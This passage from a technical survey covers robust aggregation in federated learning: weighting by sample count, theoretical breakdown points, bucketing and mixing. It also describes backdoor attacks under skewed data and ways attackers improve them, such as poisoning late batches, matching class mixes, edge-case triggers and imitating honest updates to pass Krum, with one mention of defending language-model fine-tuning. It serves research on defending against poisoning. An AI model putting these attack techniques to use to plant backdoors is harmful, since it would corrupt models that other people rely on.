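Yi and colleagues' own rule, FedRA, treats a large claim as a reason to expect a more accurate update. For honest devices with similar data, the typical distance between two updates is proportional to √(1/s_i + 1/s_j). FedRA divides the actual distance by this quantity and gives each device the score

r_i = s_i^γ Σ √(s_i s_j / (s_i + s_j)) ‖u_i − u_j‖₁

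The sum runs over the nearest updates, as in Krum, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all parameters. The server discards the devices with the highest scores and averages the rest, weighted by sample count. The experiments use γ = 0.1. At that value, a device that claims 10,000 samples instead of 100 multiplies its score by 2.2, if all other devices have 100 samples and the distances stay the same. An inflated count therefore makes a malicious update easier to catch.

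To decide how many devices to discard, the server sorts the scores and tries every split into a low and a high group. It fits a normal distribution to each group and picks the most likely split, given the total number of attackers in the population. The experimenters gave the server the true total, which an operator would not know.

On CIFAR-10 with five attackers per round, FedRA reached 60% to 63% accuracy under all three attacks tested, regardless of how many samples the attackers claimed to have. Its accuracy against flipped labels fell to 44% to 50% when most devices held only one class, compared with 49.9% for Multi-Krum. An honest device with a large dataset of one class has few similar neighbours, and its high sample count raises its score further.

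The proof that FedRA resists false counts covers fewer cases than the experiments suggest. It uses γ = 0.5, and it bounds the error relative to the true update only when the claimed count is smaller than the combined count of all honest devices in the round except the two largest. In the ten-device example, that limit is 700 samples, so the proof does not cover a claim of 10,000.

### Allowing for noisy updates from small devices

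Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, limit each device's influence instead of discarding suspicious updates. The server chooses the combined update z that minimizes

Σ s_i φ_i(‖z − u_i‖)

The function φ_i, called the Huber loss, grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold T_i and in a straight line beyond it. Updates within their thresholds pull on z as in a weighted average. Outside its threshold, a device's pull stays at s_i T_i, however far away its update is. Zhao and colleagues set

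T_i = T_0 + M/√s_i

where T_0 and M are constants. A device with few samples gets a wider threshold because its honest update is noisier, while one with many samples should be close to the others.

Their experiments with unequal data used T_i = 2/√s_i, which makes the maximum pull 2√s_i. In the ten-device example, the nine honest devices have a combined pull of up to 180. An attacker's maximum pull is 20 if it claims 100 samples, 100 if it claims 2,500, and 200 if it claims 10,000. To overpower the honest devices, it has to claim more than 8,100 samples, compared with more than 900 under a weighted median. If the server first capped the counts at 200, the attacker's pull would be at most about 28.

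The theory requires both the share of malicious devices and their share of the samples to be small. Zhao and colleagues define ε as the larger of the two, and for similar data their error bound is proportional to

(ε/(1 − 2ε)) √(m/S) + 1/√S

where S is the total number of samples. The first term grows without limit as ε approaches one half. Limiting only the number of malicious devices is not enough, because one device could hold most of the data. Limiting only their samples is not enough either, because small devices get wide thresholds. One device with 100 samples can pull with a strength of 20, but 100 fake devices with one sample each can pull with 200.

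Zhao and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 500 devices holding unequal amounts of data, 20% of them malicious and using an attack designed against it. The method performed almost as well as with equal datasets, while the other rules lost some accuracy. The analysis and the experiment assume that the reported sample counts are true. If devices can lie, the samples claimed by malicious devices must also be a small share of the total, which a cap on reported counts can help to ensure.

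### Honest devices with little data

An honest device with 30 samples has about three times as much random error in its update as one with 300. A rule that removes or discounts outliers may therefore exclude or down-weight an honest device because it has little data.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this effect in medical data from real hospitals, using three collaborations with four to six participants each. In a heart-disease data set, the smallest hospital had 30 patients, or 6% of the training data, and its updates were the most unusual. Robust rules without count weighting gave it 49% to 66% of the influence it would have had in a plain average, and the weighted median gave it none.

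In the other two data sets, however, updates from larger institutions tended to be further from the rest. In one, a collection of skin images, the median gave the largest centre 48% of an equal share of influence and the smallest centre more than 150%. Whether a device looks like an outlier therefore depends on its data and the length of its updates as well as on random error.

That largest centre held 53.4% of the images, so its update determined the weighted median even without an attack. The other five centres gained almost nothing from taking part, since leaving lowered accuracy on their own patients by at most 0.7 points. For the case where the largest centre was malicious, Malkani repeated the training without it to separate the damage done by its updates from the loss of its honest data. The updates lowered accuracy by 25.1 points under the weighted median but only 3.8 under the unweighted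 one.

It was safer to filter the updates first, counting each centre equally, and then weight the remaining updates by sample count. With this order, the same attacker did 3.0 points of damage under the trimmed mean and 1.7 under Multi-Krum. But Malkani assumed that the reported counts were true, and an attacker whose update passed the filter could still dominate the average by claiming 10,000 samples.

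### Checking the counts

A newer approach estimates a device's sample count from its update. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, first showed that even a modest false claim lowers accuracy. In a simulation with 100 devices, ten of them used per round, one device claimed three times its true amount of data, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.6 to 3.8 points under four training methods. If ten devices have equal amounts of data, tripling one count raises that device's weight from 10% to 25%.

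The FedDua method uses the fact that more samples mean more training steps. The server estimates the number of steps by dividing the total change in the model by the product of the step size, the average gradient (the direction and size of a typical step) and a correction factor. It then multiplies the number of steps by the batch size to estimate the number of samples. The server compares the correction factor with values it learned beforehand and replaces a suspicious count with its own estimate. This almost eliminated the loss of accuracy.

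But the device supplies both the average gradient and the correction factor, so an attacker could triple the estimate by leaving the factor unchanged and reporting a gradient one third of the true size. A device could also appear to have 300 photographs by training on the same 100 three times. The experiments did not test either method.

The server can also estimate a device's sample count without such reports, but this reduces privacy. In *Whispers of Data* (2025), the server trains simulated devices on its own data and adjusts their dataset size until their gradients are as long as the real device's. The paper uses this estimate to help infer which classes the device holds. The method would be a weak check on reported counts because an attacker can scale an update to any length.

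Other methods don't use sample counts. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues infer each device's reliability from how far its updates are from the consensus, which can penalize honest devices with unusual data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) optimizes the aggregation weights together with the model. Its objective includes each device's error on its own data, so if devices report that error themselves, an attacker can lie about it instead.

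*OPFL* (2026) comes closer to real verification. Each device commits to its training inputs and its result before it knows whether the server will audit it. A committee then repeats the training for the audited devices and checks that the results agree within a tolerance. This could expose a device that claims more inputs than it used, but it does not check whether the data are genuine. A device could commit to 100 copies each of 100 photographs, and the audit would confirm that it had trained correctly on 10,000 inputs.

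## How differences in data limit every defence

Many of the failures described so far are specific to one rule or one attack, and a better rule might prevent them. Differences in data also create a limit that no rule can overcome.

Suppose ten of 100 phones send updates unlike all the others. Their owners may photograph birds that nobody else sees, in which case the model needs their data. Or an attacker may control the phones and train them on false photographs chosen to produce the same updates. If the updates are identical in both cases, the server cannot tell the cases apart, so it risks either discarding valuable data or letting an attacker damage the model. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, used this argument to prove that, in general, no algorithm can find the exact best model for the honest devices, however long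 it trains.

They also showed that robust rules can fail without any attacker. For example, if an odd number of devices send either +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers, the average is close to 0, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1, so about half of the devices have no influence. On MNIST, with different digits on different devices and some digits much rarer than others, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the median only 80.4%, because the model trained with the median learned only the most common digits.

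An attacker can exploit this weakness without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, all malicious devices copy the updates of one honest device, which then has too much influence. When 5 of 25 devices did this on MNIST with strong label skew, accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. When all devices had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% with each of these rules.

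### How much honest devices disagree

To state the limit exactly, theorists measure how much the honest devices' gradients differ. The gradient ∇F_i points in the direction in which device i's error F_i rises fastest, and its length is how steeply the error rises. In the simplest form of training, each device computes one gradient per round from all its data, and its update is a step in the opposite direction.

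Let F_H be the average error of the m − f honest devices. These devices satisfy (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every possible model,

(1/(m − f)) Σ ‖∇F_i − ∇F_H‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F_H‖²

The sum runs over the honest devices, so the left side is the average squared distance between each honest device's gradient and the average of those gradients. G limits this distance at the best common model, where the average gradient is zero, and B limits how fast it grows as the average gradient gets larger.

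Two pairs of devices with a single parameter θ show the difference between G and B. In the first pair, the errors are ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², so the gradients are θ − 1 and θ + 1. Each gradient is always 1 away from their average, θ, which gives G² = 1 and B² = 0. In the second pair, the errors are ½θ² and a constant, so the gradients are θ and 0. Their average is θ/2 and each gradient is θ/2 away from it, which gives G² = 0 and B² = 1.

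The first pair of devices differ in the best value of θ, which G captures, while the second pair differ in how much θ matters, which B captures. For example, a parameter that mainly helps to recognize trucks may make almost no difference on a phone with no pictures of trucks. Much of the earlier theory used only G, but no finite G covers the second pair, because the difference between them grows without limit.

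### The breakdown point

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

f/m < 1/(2 + B²)

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. Below it, the algorithm's guaranteed error ε, meaning the amount by which F_H may exceed its minimum, is still at least

ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f G² / (m − (2 + B²)f)

Here μ is a lower limit on the curvature of F_H, which is how sharply the error rises around the best model. The proof assumes that F_H is smooth and bowl-shaped and G is greater than zero.

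The table shows the breakdown point for several values of B², and the factor f/(m − (2 + B²)f) in the error bound when 10 of 100 devices are malicious:

| B² | Breakdown point | Factor with 10 of 100 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 8 | 1/10 | no guarantee |

The factor changes little at first, then rises steeply near the breakdown point. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1% the highest practical share of malicious devices. At that share, B² would have to reach 998 before every guarantee disappeared. The breakdown point therefore matters most in small groups of devices that differ greatly.

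Allouah and colleagues looked for such a limit in an experiment on MNIST. Each of ten honest devices held images of only one digit, and between one and nine malicious devices reversed their gradients. Four robust rules, each combined with a step that makes updates more alike, failed once more than a quarter of the devices were malicious. This matches the breakdown point for B² = 2, but the experiment does not show that B² was 2 or that every other algorithm would have failed.

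### Two cases the server cannot tell apart

The proof constructs two situations in which the server receives the same messages but should reach different answers. A version with ten devices and one parameter shows how it works:

- Three devices have the error ½(θ − 10)², so their best value is 10.
- Four devices have the error θ²/200, so they are almost indifferent but slightly favour 0.
- Three devices have the error ½θ², so their best value is 0.

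In the first case, the last three devices are malicious and the best model for the seven honest ones is θ = 9.87. In the second case, the first three are malicious and the best model is θ = 0. The malicious devices send exactly what honest devices with those errors would send. More rounds of training therefore give the server no new information, and the attacker can produce these messages by data poisoning alone.

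Any value the server chooses is at least 4.93 away from the right answer in one of the two cases, so F_H is at least 5.3 above its minimum in that case. The median would settle at 0, which is correct in the second case but wrong by 9.87 in the first. Plain averaging would settle at 4.97, close to the best compromise, but attackers could move it much further by sending larger updates.

The breakdown point follows from the indifferent devices. In the first case, when θ is very large, three honest gradients are close to θ and four are close to 0. Their average is about 3θ/7, and their average squared distance from it is about 12θ²/49, which is 4/3 of the squared average. This case is therefore possible only if B² is about 4/3 or more. With f malicious devices out of m, the same ratio is (m − 2f)/f. Setting B² equal to this ratio gives f/m = 1/(2 + B²), which is 3/10 here.

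At the breakdown point, the unavoidable error has no upper limit. With B² = 4/3, the example needs a G² of only 0.29. If the first three devices' best value moves from 10 to 100 and the four indifferent devices become 100 times less sensitive, G² stays at 0.29 but the error rises from 5.3 to about 536. Below the breakdown point, B limits how insensitive those four devices can be, which keeps the error finite.

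### How close existing rules come

Allouah and colleagues also showed that a good enough robust rule would reach this limit. In their analysis, a rule has robustness coefficient κ if the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates is always at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. Training then converges if κB² < 1, with a remaining error of at most κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)).

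No rule can have a κ below f/(m − 2f). A rule that achieved this value would work up to the breakdown point, but Allouah and colleagues knew of none. With 10% of devices malicious, the lowest possible κ is 0.125, which allows any B² below 8. The best proven values are 0.84 for the trimmed mean, which allows B² only up to about 1.2, and 5.06 for the median, which allows B² only up to about 0.2.

These are guarantees for the worst case, so a rule may do better in practice. They show that the result can be improved by using a rule with a lower κ or by making the honest updates more alike before applying the rule.

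### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which makes updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s updates, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. In the example with updates of +1 and −1, about half of all random pairs contain one of each and average to 0, so the median of the pair averages is 0.

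Averaging updates in buckets of s divides the variance between honest updates by s. However, one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket, so the malicious share can rise by a factor of s. If 5 of 20 devices are malicious and s = 2, attackers may affect 5 of the 10 buckets, and the median no longer has an honest majority.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with a suitable s, the expected squared error of Krum is proportional to the share of devices that are malicious, which is the best possible dependence. The proof covers Krum only when less than a quarter of the devices are malicious. It covers the median for up to half, but the median's error bound also grows with the number of parameters.

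In their experiments without attackers, buckets of two raised the median's accuracy on the unbalanced digits from 80.4% to 95.6%. Under the mimic attack, they raised accuracy from 64.3% to 78.6% with the median and from 37.3% to 53.2% with Krum. Plain averaging still did better under that attack, at 92.7%.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) objected that an unlucky shuffle in bucketing can spread malicious updates across many buckets. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, uses no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of the m − f updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule.

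Suppose five honest devices send +1 and five send −1, and the server allows for one attacker. The server replaces each update with the average of the nine nearest updates, including itself, so the values shrink to +0.11 and −0.11. If the server allows for four attackers, it averages only six updates, and the values shrink only to +0.67 and −0.67. Mixing therefore helps less when the server must allow for more attackers.

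The proof has the same pattern. If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing gives it a coefficient of at most (8f/(m − f))(κ + 1). The table applies this to the coefficients for the basic rules:

| Rule | κ at 1% malicious | With mixing | κ at 10% malicious | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Median | 4.08 | 0.41 | 5.06 | 5.39 |
| Krum | 6.06 | 0.57 | 6.75 | 6.89 |

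When 1% of devices are malicious, mixing improves the guarantees for the median and Krum about tenfold. At 10%, it improves the guarantees for none of the three rules, and when more than one ninth of devices are malicious, it cannot improve the guarantee for any rule.

Mixing nevertheless worked well in experiments with a much higher malicious share. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 4 of 17 devices malicious. They made the label skew very high by setting the Dirichlet parameter α to 0.1 (smaller values mean more skew). The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without malicious devices, accuracy was 98.0%.

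| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing gave the highest worst-case accuracy with every rule, but it still lost about 20 points or more. These figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been less accurate.

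Like Krum, mixing compares every pair of updates, so 100 devices require 4,950 comparisons. The server must also choose f in advance. With extreme skew, an honest update's nearest neighbours may include malicious ones, and mixing then spreads their influence.

### Ignoring distant updates

In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) changed the aggregation rule itself to address a weakness in Zhao and colleagues' Huber rule. The Huber rule limits the influence of a distant update but never removes it, so several malicious updates in the same direction shift the result every round, and the shifts accumulate.

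The truncated-quadratic rule removes this pull. The server chooses the combined update z that minimizes

Σ φ(‖u_i − z‖), where φ(x) = x²/2 up to a threshold T and T²/2 beyond it

Because φ is flat beyond T, an update more than T from z has no effect on z. The server starts from an initial guess and repeatedly moves it towards the average of the updates within T of it, ten times in the experiments. For the earlier updates 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.20 and 5.00, with a threshold of 0.20, the Huber rule gives 0.19, while the truncated rule gives 0.14, exactly the average of the four honest updates.

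The server calculates T from an estimate of f and from the spread of the updates, which it measures using medians so that a few extreme values have little effect. Underestimating f can let malicious updates through. Overestimating it weakens the guarantee, but assuming that almost half of the devices were malicious made little difference in the experiments.

Wang and colleagues compared the rules under six attacks. For MNIST, they sorted half of the data by class before dividing it among 20 devices and spread the rest evenly. For CIFAR-10, they sorted 40% and used 25 devices. The table shows the lowest accuracy across the attacks:

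| Rule | MNIST, 5 of 20 malicious | MNIST, 7 of 20 malicious | CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 88.1% | 57.8% | 51.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 87.9% | 31.7% | 46.8% |
| Krum | 12.6% | 65.0% | 39.9% |
| Huber | 9.8% | 9.8% | 42.2% |
| Truncated quadratic | 95.0% | 91.5% | 68.2% |

Krum's results varied by tens of points between runs, which may explain why it appears to improve with more attackers. With 6 of 20 devices malicious and 70% of the MNIST data sorted by class, the truncated-quadratic rule still had a worst-case accuracy of 92.1%. Every other rule fell to around chance under at least one attack.

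Wang and colleagues also tested the older rules with bucketing and mixing. When half the data was sorted, bucketing failed with more than 4 of 20 devices malicious, while mixing kept accuracy high with up to 9. With 6 malicious devices and more than 80% of the data sorted, mixing failed too. The truncated-quadratic rule was more accurate than either combination throughout.

Its advantage comes mainly from attacks that send large updates. Wang and colleagues enlarged one of these attacks so that its updates were longer than honest ones, which favours a rule that discards distant updates. Against small shifts on MNIST with 7 malicious devices, the Huber rule did better, at 94.3% compared with 91.5%.

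The experiments included no attack designed to stay just inside the threshold, T. If 10% of devices are malicious, T is about three times the typical distance of an honest update from the average. Malicious updates at distance T could shift the result by about a third of that typical distance in every round.

The theory does not explain the improvement over the Huber rule either, since both have the same proven κ. When 10% of devices are malicious, this κ is 1.0, slightly worse than the trimmed mean's 0.84. Wang and colleagues also proved convergence only for the case B = 0, where disagreement has a fixed upper limit and the breakdown point is one half.

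### When the limit is less severe

The breakdown point applies to the worst case that G and B allow, and real training may be easier. A large network may fit every honest device's data at once, so that all honest gradients are zero at the same model and G = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach that model despite attackers, provided B² is small enough for the share of devices that are malicious. As honest updates shrink towards zero, malicious ones become easier to recognize.

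More data per device can also help. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) calculated the disagreement for regression, in which a model predicts a number, instead of assuming values for G and B. If each device draws s fresh samples every round, B² falls in proportion to 1/s, so with enough samples training converges for any malicious share below one half. More samples do not remove the error caused by real differences between the devices' best models.

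This is consistent with the lower breakdown point. Toso and colleagues assumed that inputs vary in the same way on every device, which in linear regression makes every device equally sensitive to each parameter. The proof by Allouah and colleagues depends on devices with very different sensitivities. Phones that photograph different things are unlikely to meet Toso and colleagues' assumption, and they reuse stored photographs rather than drawing fresh ones each round.

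The best defence also depends on what the attacker can do. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) points out that a method with a guarantee against the strongest attackers also resists weaker ones. But a different method may work better against weaker attackers. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that if attackers can only change labels and the devices' data differ enough, the error of plain averaging is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. An operator who can rule out model poisoning may therefore lose accuracy by using a robust rule.

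### Changing participants and backdoors

The theorem assumes that the same m devices take part in every round. If the server instead samples new devices each round, a lower breakdown point makes rounds with few devices even riskier. With ten devices per round and 10% of the population malicious, attackers rarely make up half of a round, but they make up more than a quarter about 7% of the time.

In their 2024 study that derived a safe round size, Allouah and colleagues ran tests on FEMNIST with 150 devices, 30 of them malicious. Even the trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing failed when the server selected fewer than 30 devices per round. They also proved that more training steps on each device reduce the error attackers cause by exploiting random noise in the updates. The extra steps do not remove the error that comes from differences in data.

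The theorem also covers only the average error on honest devices' data. A backdoor may leave that average almost unchanged, because triggered inputs are rare or absent in honest data. An algorithm could therefore meet the best possible error bound and still produce a model with a working backdoor. Exceeding the breakdown point does not mean that a particular backdoor will succeed, because success depends on the trigger and on the data that honest devices hold.

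## Backdoors when devices hold different data

Label skew makes a simple backdoor harder to plant, because a device with an unusual mix of classes is less effective at training the model to respond to the trigger. But it also makes a poisoned update harder to detect, because honest updates differ more from one another. Experiments have given conflicting results on which effect is larger, and the breakdown point can't resolve this because it concerns average error. The balance depends largely on whether the server filters updates and whether the attacker adapts to the skew.

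### The first systematic study

Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, made the first systematic study of the question. They measured skew with a heterogeneity index:

HI = 1 − (c − 1)/(C − 1)

Here c is the largest number of classes a device may hold, and C is the number of classes in the whole data set. The index is 0 when devices may hold every class and 1 when each may hold only one. With ten classes, a limit of five classes per device gives an index of 0.56.

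The experiments used FEMNIST with 179 devices and 17 per round, CIFAR-10 with 200 devices and 20 per round, and Sent140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative, with 50 devices and 10 per round. The attacker was very strong, as half the devices in each round were malicious and put a trigger on half of the samples in every batch. These devices split the trigger among themselves but did not scale up their updates.

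At each level of skew, Zawad and colleagues trained ten times, giving the malicious devices a different mix of classes each time. As skew rose, the median attack success rate fell and the ten results spread further apart. Their explanation is that a device with few classes learns those classes' features so strongly that they outweigh the trigger.

The spread came from the malicious devices' own data: with skew held constant, success rates varied widely across 25 different class mixes on those devices. The class mix often mattered more than the number of attackers or poisoned samples. This is consistent with Lian and colleagues' finding that more attackers always helped, because Zawad and colleagues divided a fixed number of poisoned samples among the attackers, so adding attackers did not add poisoned samples.

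### How an attacker can recover

The attack became much stronger when the malicious devices changed the order of their training data. Zawad and colleagues compared spreading poisoned samples evenly over ten batches with concentrating the same number in the first, middle or last five. On FEMNIST, the last five worked best, because fewer clean batches followed to overwrite the trigger. Poisoning only the final batch worked about as well with a fifth of the poisoned samples. The advantage over even spreading grew as the devices' data differed more. The attacker must control the training software to use this method, because someone who only adds false photographs to a phone cannot choose which batch they enter.

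The attacker can also choose a better class mix. Zawad and colleagues measured how far a malicious device's mix was from the overall one with the chi-squared distance:

χ² = Σ (O_k − E_k)² / E_k

O_k is the share of class k in the malicious data, and E_k is its share in all devices' data. If ten classes are equally common overall, the distance is 0 for a device with the same mix, 1 for a device with equal amounts of five classes, and 4 for a device with equal amounts of two. Attack success rose as the distance fell, and an attack whose data closely matched the overall mix could be more successful than one with more poisoned samples. Skew therefore mainly hinders attackers who have to use whatever data their devices hold.

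Zawad and colleagues also tested three defences. In the first, the server trains every device's model on balanced data of its own before averaging. In the second, a device must wait a minimum number of rounds before the server selects it again. The third misleads attackers about the overall class mix, so that they match their data to a false one. The table shows attack success rates:

| Setting | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sent140 |
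|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining at the server | 96% | 76% | 100% |
| Retraining at the server | 21% | 26% | 36% |
| Wait of 10 rounds | 87% | 83% | 100% |
| Wait of 20 rounds | 16% | 23% | 20% |
| Wait of 50 rounds | 14% | 11% | 20% |
| Attackers know the true class mix | 91% | 84% | 100% |
| Attackers misled, distance 0.5 | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Attackers misled, distance 0.9 | 24% | 18% | 10% |

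Retraining worked well, but the server held a balanced data set a tenth the size of the full one, and few operators of a federated system would have such a data set. The server also needs to see individual models, so this defence can't be used with plain secure aggregation.

The results for waiting are hard to interpret. At 17 devices per round, making each device wait 20 rounds before it is selected again requires 340 devices, but the FEMNIST experiment had only 179. The CIFAR-10 experiment would need 400 and had 200. The experiments must have differed from the stated set-up, perhaps by using smaller rounds, and that change could have weakened the attack. Waiting would add little in a large population anyway, because the server seldom selects the same device twice.

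Misleading the attackers works only if they depend on the operator for information, but they could often guess the class mix or estimate it from the devices they control.

### Why similarity tests fail under skew

Defences that compare updates by their cosine also have trouble with label skew. Suppose a model has four parameters, each of which raises the output for one of four classes, and the overall update is (1, 1, 1, 1):

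| Device | Update | Cosine with the overall update |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, all four classes | (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) | 0.998 |
| Honest, two classes | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.71 |
| Honest, one class | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.50 |
| Attacker, all four classes and a backdoor towards the fourth | (1, 1, 1, 2) | 0.94 |

If every honest device held all four classes, a threshold of 0.97 would exclude only the attacker. When the data is skewed, any threshold that excludes the attacker also excludes the two honest devices with fewer classes. Real training can reduce an honest device's cosine further, because it lowers the output for classes the device lacks. For example, an honest one-class update of (−1, −1, −1, 3) would have a cosine of 0. The test penalizes honest devices for being unusual, as it does when model widths differ.

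Zawad and colleagues compared the last layer of each device's model with that of the previous shared model. As the data became more skewed, honest devices' layers became less similar to the shared model's, in some cases less similar than those of malicious devices. Update length is no more reliable for identifying malicious devices. In a *Coward* (2025) experiment with strongly skewed data, the malicious device's updates were slightly shorter than most honest ones, while some honest devices with large, very skewed data sets looked extreme.

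Even slight skew in the devices' data can defeat a test that relies on honest devices behaving alike. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) describes drones that learn together to recognize false GPS signals. The server runs each drone's model on a set of test inputs and treats models that respond differently from the rest as suspect. When all drones had the same class mix, the test flagged every malicious contribution. When the share of false signals in a drone's data ranged from 19% to 59% (a Dirichlet α of 10), it flagged 8% of them. When the share ranged from 12% to 72% (α = 3), it flagged none.

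The full defence also used the coordinate-wise median, which gave most of the remaining protection. The backdoor's effect, measured against an honestly trained model, was 0.24 at α = 10 and 0.25 at α = 3 with the test alone, 0.07 and 0.10 with the median alone, and 0.06 and 0.10 with both.

Newer detectors handle skewed data better, at least in their developers' own tests. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reported false alarms for fewer than 10% of honest devices under skew, compared with 31% to 32% for the nearest defence of similar effectiveness. *FedGraph* (2026), a defence for fine-tuning language models, detected 91.75% of malicious devices when all devices had similar data and 85.25% when the data was skewed (α = 0.1), while its false alarms rose from 3% to 5%.

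### Backdoors on rare inputs

A backdoor lasts longer if few honest devices hold data that would correct it, as with the rare trigger sentences in the Reddit experiment. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) used this principle to design "edge-case" backdoors in *Attack of the Tails*. The attacker trains the model to mislabel real inputs that are very unlikely to occur in the ordinary data, without adding any pattern to them.

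They built five such backdoors. In CIFAR-10, for example, they labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and in a set of handwritten digits they labelled sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones. The others used photographs of people in traditional dress, tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos and, for the Reddit word predictor, sentences about Athens. The number of devices ranged from 200 for CIFAR-10 to 80,000 for the word predictor.

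The paper's analysis of a single network layer gives one reason for an attacker to choose rare inputs. The attacker wants to change the output for the chosen inputs and keep it the same for ordinary ones. The smallest parameter change that does this is inversely proportional to the distance between the layer's representations of the two kinds of input. An unusual input therefore needs a smaller change, which is harder to notice.

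Wang and colleagues tested whether honest data weakens a backdoor by giving some honest devices the attacker's rare inputs with correct labels. In all five tasks, the attack was strongest when the attacker held all of these inputs, weaker but still fairly strong when honest devices held half, and weaker still when they held 90%. Random device selection further limits how often honest devices can correct the model. If 1% of devices hold correctly labeled examples, a round of ten devices includes one of them less than 10% of the time.

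Wang and colleagues then tested five defences with one attacker taking part in every tenth round. An attacker who could only poison data got past norm clipping and the geometric median but not Krum. An attacker who also controlled the training, and kept the update small, got past every defence. Krum sometimes helped this attacker by applying the malicious update in full.

Krum also excluded honest devices with rare data. When ten honest devices held some of the Southwest pictures, Krum never chose an update from any of them. Multi-Krum did so occasionally, but only when several of these devices were in the same round. In another test, 90 devices had similar data, and one honest device had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum excluded both this device and the attacker, so the model had no backdoor but was poor at recognizing WOW's planes. Without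 a defence, the model learned to recognize them but also acquired the backdoor.

### One attacker under mild and extreme skew

Zawad and colleagues let the attacker control half of the devices in every round, while *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker only one device among 100. The server drew ten devices per round and the attack lasted 50 rounds, so the malicious device would take part about five times. The attacker imitates several devices that train in different ways and looks for a trigger that works on all of them.

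The table compares the attack success rates of DOPA and A3FL, a 2023 attack that adapts its trigger to the shared model. The rates are for CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten rounds after the attack ended. FLAME is a defence that groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise.

| Rule | A3FL, α = 0.9 | A3FL, α = 0.1 | DOPA, α = 0.9 | DOPA, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.2% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
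| Norm bounding, C = 1 | 99.2% | 13.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 11.2% | 70.6% | 42.8% | 46.9% |
| Median | 13.4% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 23.2% | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| FLTrust | 25.3% | 2.6% | 46.0% | 37.9% |
| FLAME | 8.1% | 11.8% | 99.1% | 100% |

Extreme skew reduced A3FL's success from 99% to 17% under plain, unfiltered averaging, but raised it from 11% to 71% under Krum. Qin and colleagues explain that honest updates differ so much under extreme skew that a malicious one no longer stands out, and Krum then adopts it without averaging it with the others. The median and the trimmed mean do not select whole updates, and extreme skew weakened A3FL under both.

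DOPA was much less sensitive to skew, but its success rates must be compared with a high baseline. When Qin and colleagues applied its trigger to a model that had not been poisoned, the trigger still produced the attacker's chosen output 50.4% of the time, because it partly exploits a weakness that ordinary training leaves in the classifier. The rates of 38% to 47% under Krum and FLTrust are therefore not evidence of a planted backdoor. In some runs with Krum, the trigger worked 40% to 50% of the time even though the server never accepted a malicious update, so even perfect filtering of updates would not stop this trigger completely.

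The attack was less general than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, DOPA's success at α = 0.9 was 78% under plain averaging, 20% under the median and below 2% under Krum and FLAME. All experiments used a single random seed, and another seed could give noticeably different results because the number of rounds that include the attacker varies by chance. Random selection would include the attacker in two or fewer of 50 rounds about 11% of the time.

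### Imitating honest updates to get past Krum

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, studied an attack designed for Krum's selection rule. The attackers train clean models on their own data to estimate what honest updates look like, then shape their poisoned updates to resemble them. There were 100 devices, with ten in each round and up to three of those malicious. On CIFAR-10, with three attackers per round, the final results were:

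| Attack | Krum: accuracy / attack success | Multi-Krum: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up backdoor | 84.0% / 7.9% | 94.4% / 5.4% |
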